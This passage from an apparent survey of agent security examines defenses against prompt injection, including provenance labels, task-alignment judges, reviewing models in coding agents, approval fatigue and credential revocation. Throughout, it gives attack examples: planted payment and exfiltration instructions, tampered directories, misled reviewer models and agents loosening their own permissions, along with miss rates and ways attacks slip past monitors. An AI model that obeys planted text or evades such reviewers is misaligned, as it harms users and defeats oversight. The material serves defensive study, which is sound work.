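Label creep is especially severe with language models. An ordinary program's source code shows which inputs affect which outputs, but any text in a model's conversation could in theory influence the next tool call, as Zhong and colleagues point out. A cautious harness therefore has to treat each call as influenced by all the text before it. An agent that works through a screen has this problem almost immediately, because most screens mix trusted menus with text that strangers wrote. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, labeling the entire screen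 as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless.

Dividing the work among several agents reduces the spread, because each agent reads less. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* finds that the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. At most 10 pairs might exchange data among five agents, and at most 190 among twenty.

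### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system adapts Willison's dual LLM pattern by using labels to decide what to hide from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It hides part of a tool result in a variable only if that part would make the context label more restrictive, so trusted results stay visible.

FIDES could complete the task with the supplier's e-mail in three steps:

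1. The planner calls the mail tool, and FIDES stores the body of the e-mail in a variable.
2. The planner has a quarantined model, which has no tools, summarize the contents. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable with the label U.
3. The planner calls the sending tool with the manager's address and the name of the second variable. FIDES inserts the summary only when it makes the call.

The planner never reads the supplier's text, so the context label stays T and the assistant keeps all ten tools. The policy for sending can require a trusted context and a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

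CaMeL is stricter than FIDES because its planner writes a program from the user's request alone, which an interpreter then runs. Kolluri and colleagues explain that this plan cannot depend on results obtained during the run, whereas the FIDES planner may read a variable's contents and lose permissions as a result.

*SPA* (2026), another system that plans first, keeps labels accurate in plans with branches by making every step in a branch inherit the label of the branch's condition. For example, a plan might create a calendar event only if a stranger's e-mail mentions a meeting. Even if the event contains only trusted data, the stranger influenced whether the step runs, so the step inherits the e-mail's low integrity. SPA also labels a summary of an untrusted e-mail as untrusted, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having a model rewrite it.

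### RTBAS

Zhong and colleagues take a different approach in RTBAS. They let the model read tool results but try to determine which parts of the conversation its next step needs. Before each step, RTBAS does the following:

1. A program called a screener marks the parts of the conversation that seem relevant.
2. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts.
3. It removes every part with a label more restrictive than the combined one.
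4. The model proposes a tool call based on what is left.
5. RTBAS compares the combined label with the tool's policy and asks the user to confirm the call if it fails.

A screener can use a second language model to judge which parts of the input are relevant, or a small neural network to estimate relevance from attention scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on each part.

In one example from RTBAS, an attacker called Mallory sends the user a small payment whose description tells the agent to send her $100. The agent reads this description, and the user then asks it to pay their landlord. If the screener marks the description as irrelevant, RTBAS removes it and the payment to the landlord goes ahead. If the screener wrongly marks it as relevant, the model can still read Mallory's instruction, but the combined label is now U, so any payment needs the user's confirmation.

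The screener can also remove something the model needs, and the task may then fail. Its mistakes therefore cause extra confirmations or unfinished work, but they don't let untrusted text trigger a payment unnoticed. This matters because a language model used as a screener also reads the attacker's text.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a call and keeps only their labels. In a test with one agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, but in 3.9% of episodes it missed an input that had contributed, which made the call look more trustworthy than it was.

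### PACT

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies trust requirements to individual arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and e-mail the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the e-mail but must not determine the recipient.

Their system, PACT, assigns each argument one of six roles. *Targets*, such as recipients and file paths, *commands* and *credentials* direct the agent's authority, while *content* is the text it delivers. *Selectors* choose objects, and *control* arguments change how a tool behaves. For each value, PACT also records its sources O, its trust level τ and any outstanding obligations B, which are checks that the value still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, PACT keeps all their sources and obligations and the lower trust level:

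merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

Before a call, PACT checks each value against the requirements of its role. For example, a recipient might have to be at least as trusted as the user's own words, while a message body can come from any web page.

Fan and colleagues prove that a rule that judges only the call as a whole cannot distinguish a legitimate e-mail from an attack. In the legitimate case, the recipient comes from the user and the body comes from an untrusted page. In the attack, both come from the page. Both calls contain untrusted data, so a rule that checks only for untrusted data must block both or allow both.

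They count FIDES among the systems with this weakness. That is hard to reconcile with the FIDES paper, where Costa and colleagues explicitly describe requiring a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

More importantly, unlike FIDES, PACT doesn't require a trusted context, so untrusted text can influence which tool the planner chooses. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT doesn't cover attacks that make the model call a dangerous tool using only trusted values. For example, a web page might persuade the agent to pay the landlord a second time, using the account number and amount that the user gave for the first payment. Each argument would pass PACT's check, but FIDES would block the payment if its planner had read the page, because the context would be labeled U.

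PACT also has to infer the source of each value, using text matching, fixed rules and a language model. In a test on 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly about 77% of the time. When the source is unclear, it assigns the lower trust level, which is safer but blocks more legitimate calls.

### Filling in and enlarging an authorization

SARA, a system from August 2026, leaves an agent's consequential tools available after the agent reads untrusted text. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) introduces it with an example in which a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search to learn the file's identifier. Suppose the search result contains the identifier, but also a request to send a copy to attacker@example.com.

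The user asked the agent to send that report but did not know its identifier, so using the identifier only supplies a missing detail. Sending a copy to the second address would add a recipient the user did not authorize. Under SARA's rule, content may supply the details of an authorized task but may not add operations or recipients, or widen the task's scope.

SARA derives a contract from the user's request. The contract lists the permitted effects and operations, their scope and any values the user supplied, and it sets an upper bound on what the agent may do throughout the task. After each tool result, a separate model called the Action Probe examines the text without access to the user's request. It checks whether the text urges an action that the agent's tools could carry out, not whether the text is malicious. In this case, the Probe records the e-mail tool, its recipient argument and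 the attacker's address.

From then on, SARA reviews every call that has outside effects. It allows a call only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The operation, target and scope are within the contract.
- Any objects the call depends on come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- Each argument has an acceptable source, such as the user's request, a successful earlier call or a harmless default.

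Sending the report to Alice passes because the user named her and a permitted search returned the file's identifier. Sending a copy to the second recipient fails because the contract doesn't include them.

The second condition lets the agent use details that nobody knew in advance. When the designers tested the system without the record of successful calls, task completion under attack fell by about 10 percentage points. But an attacker could exploit the record if the agent saved the attacker's address in a note and later read the note back. The address would then appear in the result of a permitted call, just like the file's identifier.

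SARA prevents this with a rule called No-History-Promotion. If a value first arrived as part of an action that outside text urged, it doesn't become an acceptable argument for that action just because it reappears in the history. The user can still authorize the value by naming it in the request. The rule doesn't block an address that outside text gives only as contact information, because that creates no record linking the address to an urged action.

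In the example with ten tools, SARA would let the assistant send the summary to the manager after reading the supplier's e-mail. But its verdicts depend on semantic judgments that can be wrong, and the paper offers no formal guarantee. The harness can instead use the T and U labels and the policy to compute whether to allow the action.

### Tasks whose next step is in the content

Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer would complete it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three latest e-mails to a colleague is data independent, but creating a calendar event only if one of them requests a meeting is data dependent. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, they classify about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as data dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

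FIDES can handle the meeting request by limiting what the planner learns. The planner has the quarantined model check whether the e-mail contains a request and return only yes or no. A sender can influence this answer, but it carries only one bit, so a policy can accept it as a basis for creating the event. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable. The planner can also provide a list of possible actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the e-mail. An attacker might influence which action the agent takes but couldn't add one to the list.

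Some tasks can't be reduced to a short list. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an e-mail containing ten things to do, each of which requires a consequential action. Once the planner reads it, the context becomes untrusted (U) and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. Their agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the user to endorse the e-mail. The harness then relabels the text as trusted (T), and the agent carries out all ten actions without asking again. Prudentia also has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted text unless the task needs it.

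Endorsement is riskier than approving individual actions because the user vouches for the whole text. The web page in Fishbein's attack on Kiro contained invisible instructions, and a user who endorsed such a page would also endorse the part they couldn't see.

When untrusted data keeps an action from meeting a policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the action. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the recipe site, which is untrusted, so the purchase can't meet a policy that requires trusted data and needs the user's confirmation. This works for an occasional purchase, but an agent that asked at every step would encourage the careless approvals that RTBAS is meant to reduce.

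Endorsement is also an exception to the rule that permissions only shrink, because it gives the agent permissions it would otherwise have lost. Other systems allow similar exceptions but limit them. PACT lets a trusted procedure certify a value, but only for a particular check and role, and it keeps the record of the value's sources. APPA lets a program assign a definite label to unlabeled data, but only up to a limit set in advance. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier finds no injection in it, and warn that this may weaken the guarantee. An attacker who deceived the classifier could influence the planner while the agent still had all its permissions.

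SARA allows many data-dependent steps without an exception, as long as the user's request covers them. A request to follow whatever instructions a document contains sets no useful limit, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes this case from the protection SARA aims to provide.

### Harm through permitted values

Even if every call satisfies the policy, an attacker can cause harm through the values the policy lets them supply. In FIDES, an e-mail could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, and the agent would send it. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, but then the agent could not send a summary of a stranger's e-mail. Their calendar example has the same weakness, because the stranger's e-mail determines the date and the participants.

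The report for Alice could also go to the wrong person. If the user gives only her name, the agent has to look up her address in a directory. An attacker who can edit the directory might replace the address without adding any instruction. The Action Probe would then have nothing to record, and the false address would look like an ordinary detail of the task. SARA's threat model excludes harm that comes only from relying on false data.

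Confidentiality labels can stop some of these attacks. If only employees may read the report, checking the recipient's actual address would prevent it from being sent to an outsider, no matter who supplied the address. The same policy would have blocked the data leak in EchoLeak if the harness had treated web requests as messages to outsiders.

But these labels track only data that the agent passes on directly. If an agent replies to a stranger only when a private record contains a certain word, the reply reveals that the record contains that word, even if it quotes nothing. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks, because doing so would essentially mean blocking every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything private.

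Labels also can't show whether a permitted value is correct. If the policy lets a supplier's invoice determine the payment amount, the agent may pay the right supplier too much. If the policy requires a trusted amount, the agent can't pay the invoice until the user confirms the amount.

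## The case for judging each action against the user's task

When an agent pays a supplier's invoice, a provenance label can show that the amount came from the supplier, but not whether the user wanted to pay it. Some researchers and makers of coding agents argue that an action should go ahead only if it serves what the user asked for. In open-ended work, a user describes a goal in a sentence or two and the agent works out the steps as it goes, so nobody can write a rule for each step beforehand. Instead, a person, a second language model, or a program that reruns the agent under different conditions has to compare each proposed action with the request.

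Such a judge could stop the e-mail assistant from forwarding an invoice when nobody asked it to, even if its permissions allow it. It could also stop the coding agent from loosening its own settings, because a user who asks about project notes hasn't asked for new permissions.

### Task Shield

Many filters for planted text look for harmful instructions. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, look instead for instructions that don't contribute to anything the user asked for. Their system works in four steps:

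1. A language model extracts the instructions in the user's messages and stores them as goals.
2. It extracts the instructions in the agent's plans and in tool outputs, including implicit ones.
3. It gives each of these instructions a score from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each goal, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is 0, Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. If the agent has already proposed a tool call for that instruction, Task Shield blocks the call.

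The scores allow for intermediate steps. If the user asks for a dentist's appointment, looking up the phone number contributes to that goal even though the user never mentioned it. But any total above 0 passes, so an attacker's action may need only a weak connection to the user's task.

In AgentDojo's simulated tasks with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the most effective of three attacks from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised task utility under that attack from 50.08% to 69.79%, presumably because the agent returned to the user's work.

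### MELON

A hijacked agent follows the planted text regardless of what its user asked for. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) uses this to detect attacks. At each step, it runs the model a second time with the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that asks the model to summarize those outputs and carry out any instructions in them.

The second run should produce no tool calls if the content contains no instructions, but if it contains a planted instruction, the run will usually produce a call that follows it. MELON saves these calls because the real agent may work on the user's task for several steps before it turns to the attacker's. It compares the saved calls with the call the agent is about to make in the real run. Like AARM, it uses cosine similarity to measure how close they are in meaning, and it stops the agent if the similarity exceeds 0.8.

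With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced task utility from 80.41% to 68.04% when there was no attack, and it roughly doubles the number of model calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In almost three quarters of them, the attacker needed only a text answer, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON can't detect these attacks because it compares only tool calls.

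### A to-do list that gives the orders

The two methods give different results when a user tells an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. Suppose the tasks are to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries, and the agent proposes to pay the bill.

When a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that includes paying a bill, Task Shield stores completing the list as the user's goal. It allows the payment because paying the bill contributes to that goal. Jia and colleagues use this list as an example of tool output that legitimately defines the user's tasks.

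MELON gives the model the same list with the neutral prompt. Since the list consists of instructions, the model proposes paying the bill in this second run too. The two calls match, so MELON stops the agent. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the harmless tasks (9.28%), all of which involved requests of this sort. They argue that these weren't really errors, because the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions that nobody had verified.

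Suppose somebody else can edit the list and adds a line telling the agent to send $100 to an unfamiliar account. That payment also contributes to completing the list, so Task Shield would probably allow it. MELON would stop it, but would also stop the electricity bill payment. Whether a payment should go through depends on who can write to the list, which neither test checks. A provenance label on each line could show where it came from.

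### Certificates drawn from the request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses only the user's own message to decide what a request covers. Software turns the message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the resources and the limits on effects. Attachments, web pages, memory and the agent's earlier answers can't add anything to the certificate. If the user asks for a summary of this period's records, the certificate covers reading and summarizing, so the export tool is removed from the agent's list even though the credential would allow an export. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call to create one for 2,350 fails the check.

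A certificate can only narrow the permissions that an administrator has set. For a user request u and an application a,

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a),

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". This holds even if the model that drafts the certificate misreads the request. However, a misreading can still leave the agent with more access than the user's request justified.

In Zhu and Wang's end-to-end tests with real models, the agents completed no unsafe action. But their measure of accepted unsafe authority still ranged from 9% to 27%, all of it in drafts that the system never executed. A stricter procedure removed these drafts but substantially reduced the amount of work completed.

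Requests that unfold in stages need more than one certificate. If a user wants to see duplicate records and then choose one to delete, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The system issues a certificate for the deletion after the user picks one. *ToolFence* (2026) likewise compiles an agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent receives any outside content.

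### Reviewing models in coding agents

Claude Code and Codex both offer a mode in which a second model decides on actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage review. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning more carefully. The second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through in a set of 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

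In Codex, most commands run inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewing model decides whether to approve requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

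| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Information the reviewing model receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
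| Leaks or attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.9% of requests to go beyond the sandbox |

The makers used different test cases, so these figures don't show which reviewing model is better. The 0.7% for Codex also excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. The model missed 9.8% when those were included, though Trębacz and colleagues think most of these misses weren't serious.

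In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewing setups could tell permitted operations from forbidden ones. They kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission. A refund, for example, might be permitted under an active delegation and forbidden after someone revoked that delegation. Two of the eight setups judged all 160 test cases correctly, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. When asked for a structured explanation, one small model gave no usable decision in about three quarters of the cases. The software treated each failure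 as a refusal, so a block doesn't always reflect a judgment.

### When the judge reads the planted text

The main objection to this approach is that the judge may be open to the same manipulation as the agent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* points out that a model has to read outside content to decide whether it is malicious, and that earlier studies have shown planted text can manipulate such models. Task Shield is exposed because its model extracts instructions from tool outputs, and so is Codex, because its reviewing model receives them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Codex's reviewing model into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. Attackers who adapt to a particular defense make the problem harder.

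A judge that doesn't see the original text may still read an account shaped by it. An agent that has followed planted instructions can claim that its target is safe or that the user already agreed. When one agent delegates work to another, its instructions take the place of the user's message, so a task that came from an attacker can look authorized to a model reviewing the second agent. Anthropic therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results. The first review can stop the work, but the second only adds a warning.

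### Withholding the planted text

One reply is to show the judge only the user's request and the proposed action. Claude Code's reviewing model, for example, receives neither tool outputs nor the agent's prose. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to an outside address "for validation". The reviewing model can reject the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked to send the secrets. When Anthropic also included the agent's prose and the tool outputs, the model performed worse on overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

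This design gives great weight to the user's message. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by putting an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to make the agent propose a particular call. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. That is usually the right behavior for a check based on the user's wishes, but it offers little protection when an attacker's text arrives as the user's message, as with the pre-filled chat links that Microsoft found.

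The judge also loses facts it may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the judge can't determine whether the agent took that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Claude Code's rules call for blocking the action if the ID was a guess.

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps a reviewer to see the agent's stated reason for an action. A small model reviewed a stronger model's commands on 96 ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up storage. Ten runs included an unauthorized action when the reviewer saw the user's words and the command but not the agent's reason, compared with two when it also saw the agent's goal and a verified quotation from the user. But the number of runs with unfinished work rose from 76 to 87, so part of the improvement came from the agent doing less. The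 tests did not include an attacker, who could have used the stated goal to mislead the reviewer.

In a third arrangement, the stronger model had no tools and could only describe each step, while the small model wrote the actual call. This didn't reduce unauthorized actions compared with the reviewer that wasn't given the agent's reason. It did help when the stronger model added unrequested work, because the small model could carry out only the authorized part. It completed the user's task in 27 of 30 such runs, compared with 16 for a reviewer that could only accept or refuse a whole command.

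None of these judges could check which object the user meant. After Wang and colleagues clarified the benchmark's wording, every arrangement still changed a wrong object in 40% to 49% of the runs in which it changed anything. A judge that reads tool outputs could look the object up, but an attacker might have written those outputs.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) bases approval on a command's consequences. Its harness can roll a command back if the approver blocks it, which helps when a command appears to match the user's request but does more than the user asked.

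### Fixed rules around the judge

A second reply is to constrain the judge with rules it can't override. Zhu and Wang's certificates work within limits set by an administrator. In Claude Code, the reviewing model is never supposed to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To run one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command personally.

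Planted text also shouldn't be able to change which judge reviews the agent's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode. If the file sets a session to run without permission checks, Claude Code starts with manual approval instead.

Fixed rules can also keep an action from reaching the reviewing model. Claude Code allows edits inside the project without review because users can inspect them later in version control. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a news summary of an independent stress test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many risky changes avoided the reviewing model because the agent made them by editing project files. The testers chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate the miss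 rate in everyday use. The exemption matters for permission changes because Anthropic instructs the reviewing model to block changes to the agent's own permission settings, and the model can block only the edits that the harness sends to it.

Adding a second judge can do more harm than good. In another test by Jing and colleagues, a reviewing model approved only one forbidden request out of 448. A second model, which could veto the first one's approvals, blocked that request but also rejected 171 permitted ones.

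### Approval by a person

People can settle cases that neither rules nor models can. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) compare sensitive tool arguments, such as destinations, with the user's intent in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their system completed 46.7% of harmless tasks by itself and 93.3% when it could ask for confirmation. They supplied the correct intent in advance and haven't yet studied how well real people would handle these requests.

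Evidence from coding agents suggests that people review permission prompts poorly when the prompts are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

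Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were asked to approve. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an ordinary developer, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline within sessions is what approval fatigue would produce.

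The results support asking people less often, but that wouldn't be enough, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The form of the question may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably want a different plan, but a rejection rate that high suggests that users read the plans.

An attacker could also tire reviewers on purpose. Zhu and Wang list a threat in which planted text leads an agent to produce so many plausible drafts that the reviewer stops checking them. Their remedy includes a limit on the number of drafts. Claude Code and Codex both stop an agent after three denials in a row. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

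### Saved approvals

Users who tire of permission prompts often save an approval as a standing grant. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules for running interpreters such as Python at another 43%. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so interpreter rules are nearly as broad as rules that allow any command. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

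Such a rule changes the agent's effective permissions for every later task it covers. The user agrees to it while looking at one harmless command, but it may later allow a different command that planted text has produced. Content in a repository can also influence how broad a permission an agent asks for, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Abuse*.

A saved rule that approves an action in advance can also let it skip review. Codex's reviewing model checks only actions that would otherwise need approval, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" the reviewer is meant to guard. OpenAI recommends rules for precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, though such a rule is only as safe as the files those tests run. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules in auto mode but leaves them in the settings file, so they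 apply again when the user switches to another mode.

An approval can be as narrow as a single action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the session. If Codex's reviewing model denies an action, the user can override the denial for one retry of exactly that action. The model also reviews the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This kind of approval creates no lasting rule, but by the time the action runs, it may no longer match what the user approved.

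## How long a permission check stays valid

A user may approve a command that runs a script, and another program may rewrite the script before the command starts. The approval was sound when given, but it no longer matches what the script will do. Any check on an agent can go out of date like this, and the four views imply different answers about how often to repeat it. A designer who fixes the limits in advance checks once, before the session. Runtime authorization, provenance labels and judging models check again at each action. Many existing access systems fall in between, because an agent's credential stays valid until it expires. Some researchers think even a check at each call comes too early, and want one at the moment the effect becomes permanent.

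### The gap between check and use

In a *time of check to time of use* (TOCTOU) fault, software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software acts on the old answer. Operating systems can prevent this by locking a file or by making the check and the use *atomic*, so that nothing else can happen between them. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that agents have no such atomic steps, because the model makes a new plan for every prompt and reasons between tool calls. They tested 66 tasks and combined three defenses, which reduced the rate of TOCTOU flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey.

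The gap can be long when an agent proves its access with a token, a piece of data that a service accepts until a set time. Suppose a token lasts 60 minutes and the user withdraws the underlying grant after 5. If the service looks only at the expiry time, the agent can continue for another 55 minutes. At one call every two seconds, that allows

55 × 60 ÷ 2 = 1,650 calls

that nobody authorizes any more. In general, an agent that makes r calls per second with a token of lifetime L can make r × (L − t) calls after a withdrawal at time t. Five-minute tokens would limit this agent to 150 such calls, but an agent that makes ten calls per second could still make 3,000.

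*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore proposes limiting a credential by number of operations instead of time. If a token covers 50 calls, the agent can make at most 50 after its permission is withdrawn, however fast it works. In one simulated scenario, such a limit reduced unauthorized operations by a factor of 120, though the simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic. The limit also counts all calls equally, even though a single payment can do harm when fifty searches may do none.

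*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking permissions at each access to data, together with a limit on operations. It also describes a check at completion, before the agent returns its results. This final check would matter if, for example, a user lost access to some figures while the agent was writing a report about them.

### Shorter and narrower tokens

The simplest remedy is to shorten a token's life. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares this with two others. If tokens last five minutes, withdrawing a permission takes effect at the next renewal. The service can instead check each token with the issuer before accepting it. This adds a network request, but the overhead is usually small enough to be worthwhile. If one agent has delegated access to another, each token can also identify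 its parent token, so the service can follow the chain back to the original grant. Revoking any token in the chain then disables everything below it, but long chains take longer to check.

Without such a link, revoking one token may leave others valid. OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to online services, lets a program request that a particular token be revoked. But the agent may already have used that token to obtain another, or to start a queued job that may never check the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats a revocation as complete only when the system has accounted for everything derived from the original grant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems where agents can pass on tokens without contacting the issuer.

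Two other OAuth standards make tokens more specific. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program requests a token to act on someone's behalf. With delegation, the agent acts for the user under its own identity, and the service can see both identities. Rich authorization requests let a program request permission for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission. Both standards can limit what an agent can do with an outdated token, but neither shortens the token's lifetime. AgentCap's single-use payment token is both narrow in scope and short-lived.

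Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a customer's dashboard. Her confirmation lets the assistant file one request and expires if unused. After an approver agrees, a separate service rechecks that Emily is eligible and that the approver has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has stopped working with that customer, the process pauses for review. The assistant never holds the credential that grants access, so it can't skip the second check.

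### Events that can end access early

A service doesn't have to wait for a token to expire if another service can tell it that something has changed. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP), define eight kinds of message for this purpose:

- someone revoked a session
- a fact recorded in a token changed, such as the holder's role
- a password or other credential changed
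- the login method became stronger or weaker
- a device started or stopped complying with policy
- a service established a session
- a service observed a session in use
- the assessed risk of a user, device, session or other subject changed

None of these messages is specifically for reporting that an agent has read hostile content. The closest is the change in risk message, in which the sender names the subject, gives the new risk as low, medium or high, and should state a reason. A harness could use it to report that a session's risk rose to high after the agent opened a stranger's web page. But the harness and the receiving service would first have to agree on what that reason means and which permissions the service should withdraw. The harness could use provenance labels to send the message whenever untrusted text entered the context, but it would then also send it for many harmless pages.

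The related RISC standard, *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025), doesn't fill the gap because its events concern accounts, such as the deletion of an account or a required change of credentials. CAEP and RISC are both finished, as Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals* reports, but their use is still narrow. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for revoked sessions and changed credentials, so a product may comply with it and still ignore changes in risk. Surapani and colleagues list detected injections and memory poisoning among the reasons to revoke an agent's credentials, but CAEP has no dedicated event for either that products from different makers could share.

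### Decisions that continue during use

In the *usage control* model, which Park and Sandhu described in 2004, a system keeps deciding whether to allow access while the access is in use, whereas an ordinary access check happens once, when the request arrives. The system can withdraw access partway through, and the use itself can change the facts that the decision depends on. For example, a policy might let an agent export customer records only while a support case is open, and count each record against a limit. The export would stop when someone closed the case or the agent reached the limit.

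This works well for exports and long sessions, but a payment can't be stopped partway through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose permissions carry a version number, called an epoch. The system authorizes an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42, although nobody has edited the policy or changed the agent. A program that treats every queued order as approved would still send this one to the broker, while a program that compares the epochs would reject it.

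Comparing the epochs just before sending the order makes the gap very short but doesn't remove it, because the epoch could still change before the broker accepts the order. To prevent that, the comparison and the effect have to be one atomic step, which the system where the effect happens must support. Shajari acknowledges that the strength of the protection depends on this step, and tested the design only with a simulated broker.

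### Seventeen advisories

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) searched public security advisories and found 17 such failures in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. All 17 have since been fixed.

In five of the cases, an approval stayed valid after the facts it was based on had changed. Cursor's users approved a tool server, but the command that started it could later change without a new approval. OpenClaw ran approved scripts after someone had rewritten them. It also ran approved commands after a change in the search path made the same name refer to a different program, and used an approved folder after a link had come to point elsewhere. Finally, it carried out a queued action even though the administrator had tightened the policy while it was waiting.

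In the other 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product did, and nothing had changed since it was given. A user of Claude Code could approve a plugin at one exact version but get the newest code on a branch with the same name. OpenClaw showed users a command without some of its arguments, and a standing approval for file transfers to one machine also allowed transfers to another.

More frequent checks would not have helped in these 12 cases, because checking the same approval again would have produced the same wrong answer. The products needed approvals that specified the action more precisely, or a comparison between the approved action and the executed one. The vendors' classifications fit this reading, since they labeled four of the five changed-fact cases as TOCTOU faults and none of the 12.

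The advisories can't show how common either failure is. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro also excluded approvals that an agent had forged or granted to itself, so attacks like the one on GitHub Copilot's settings file are not counted.

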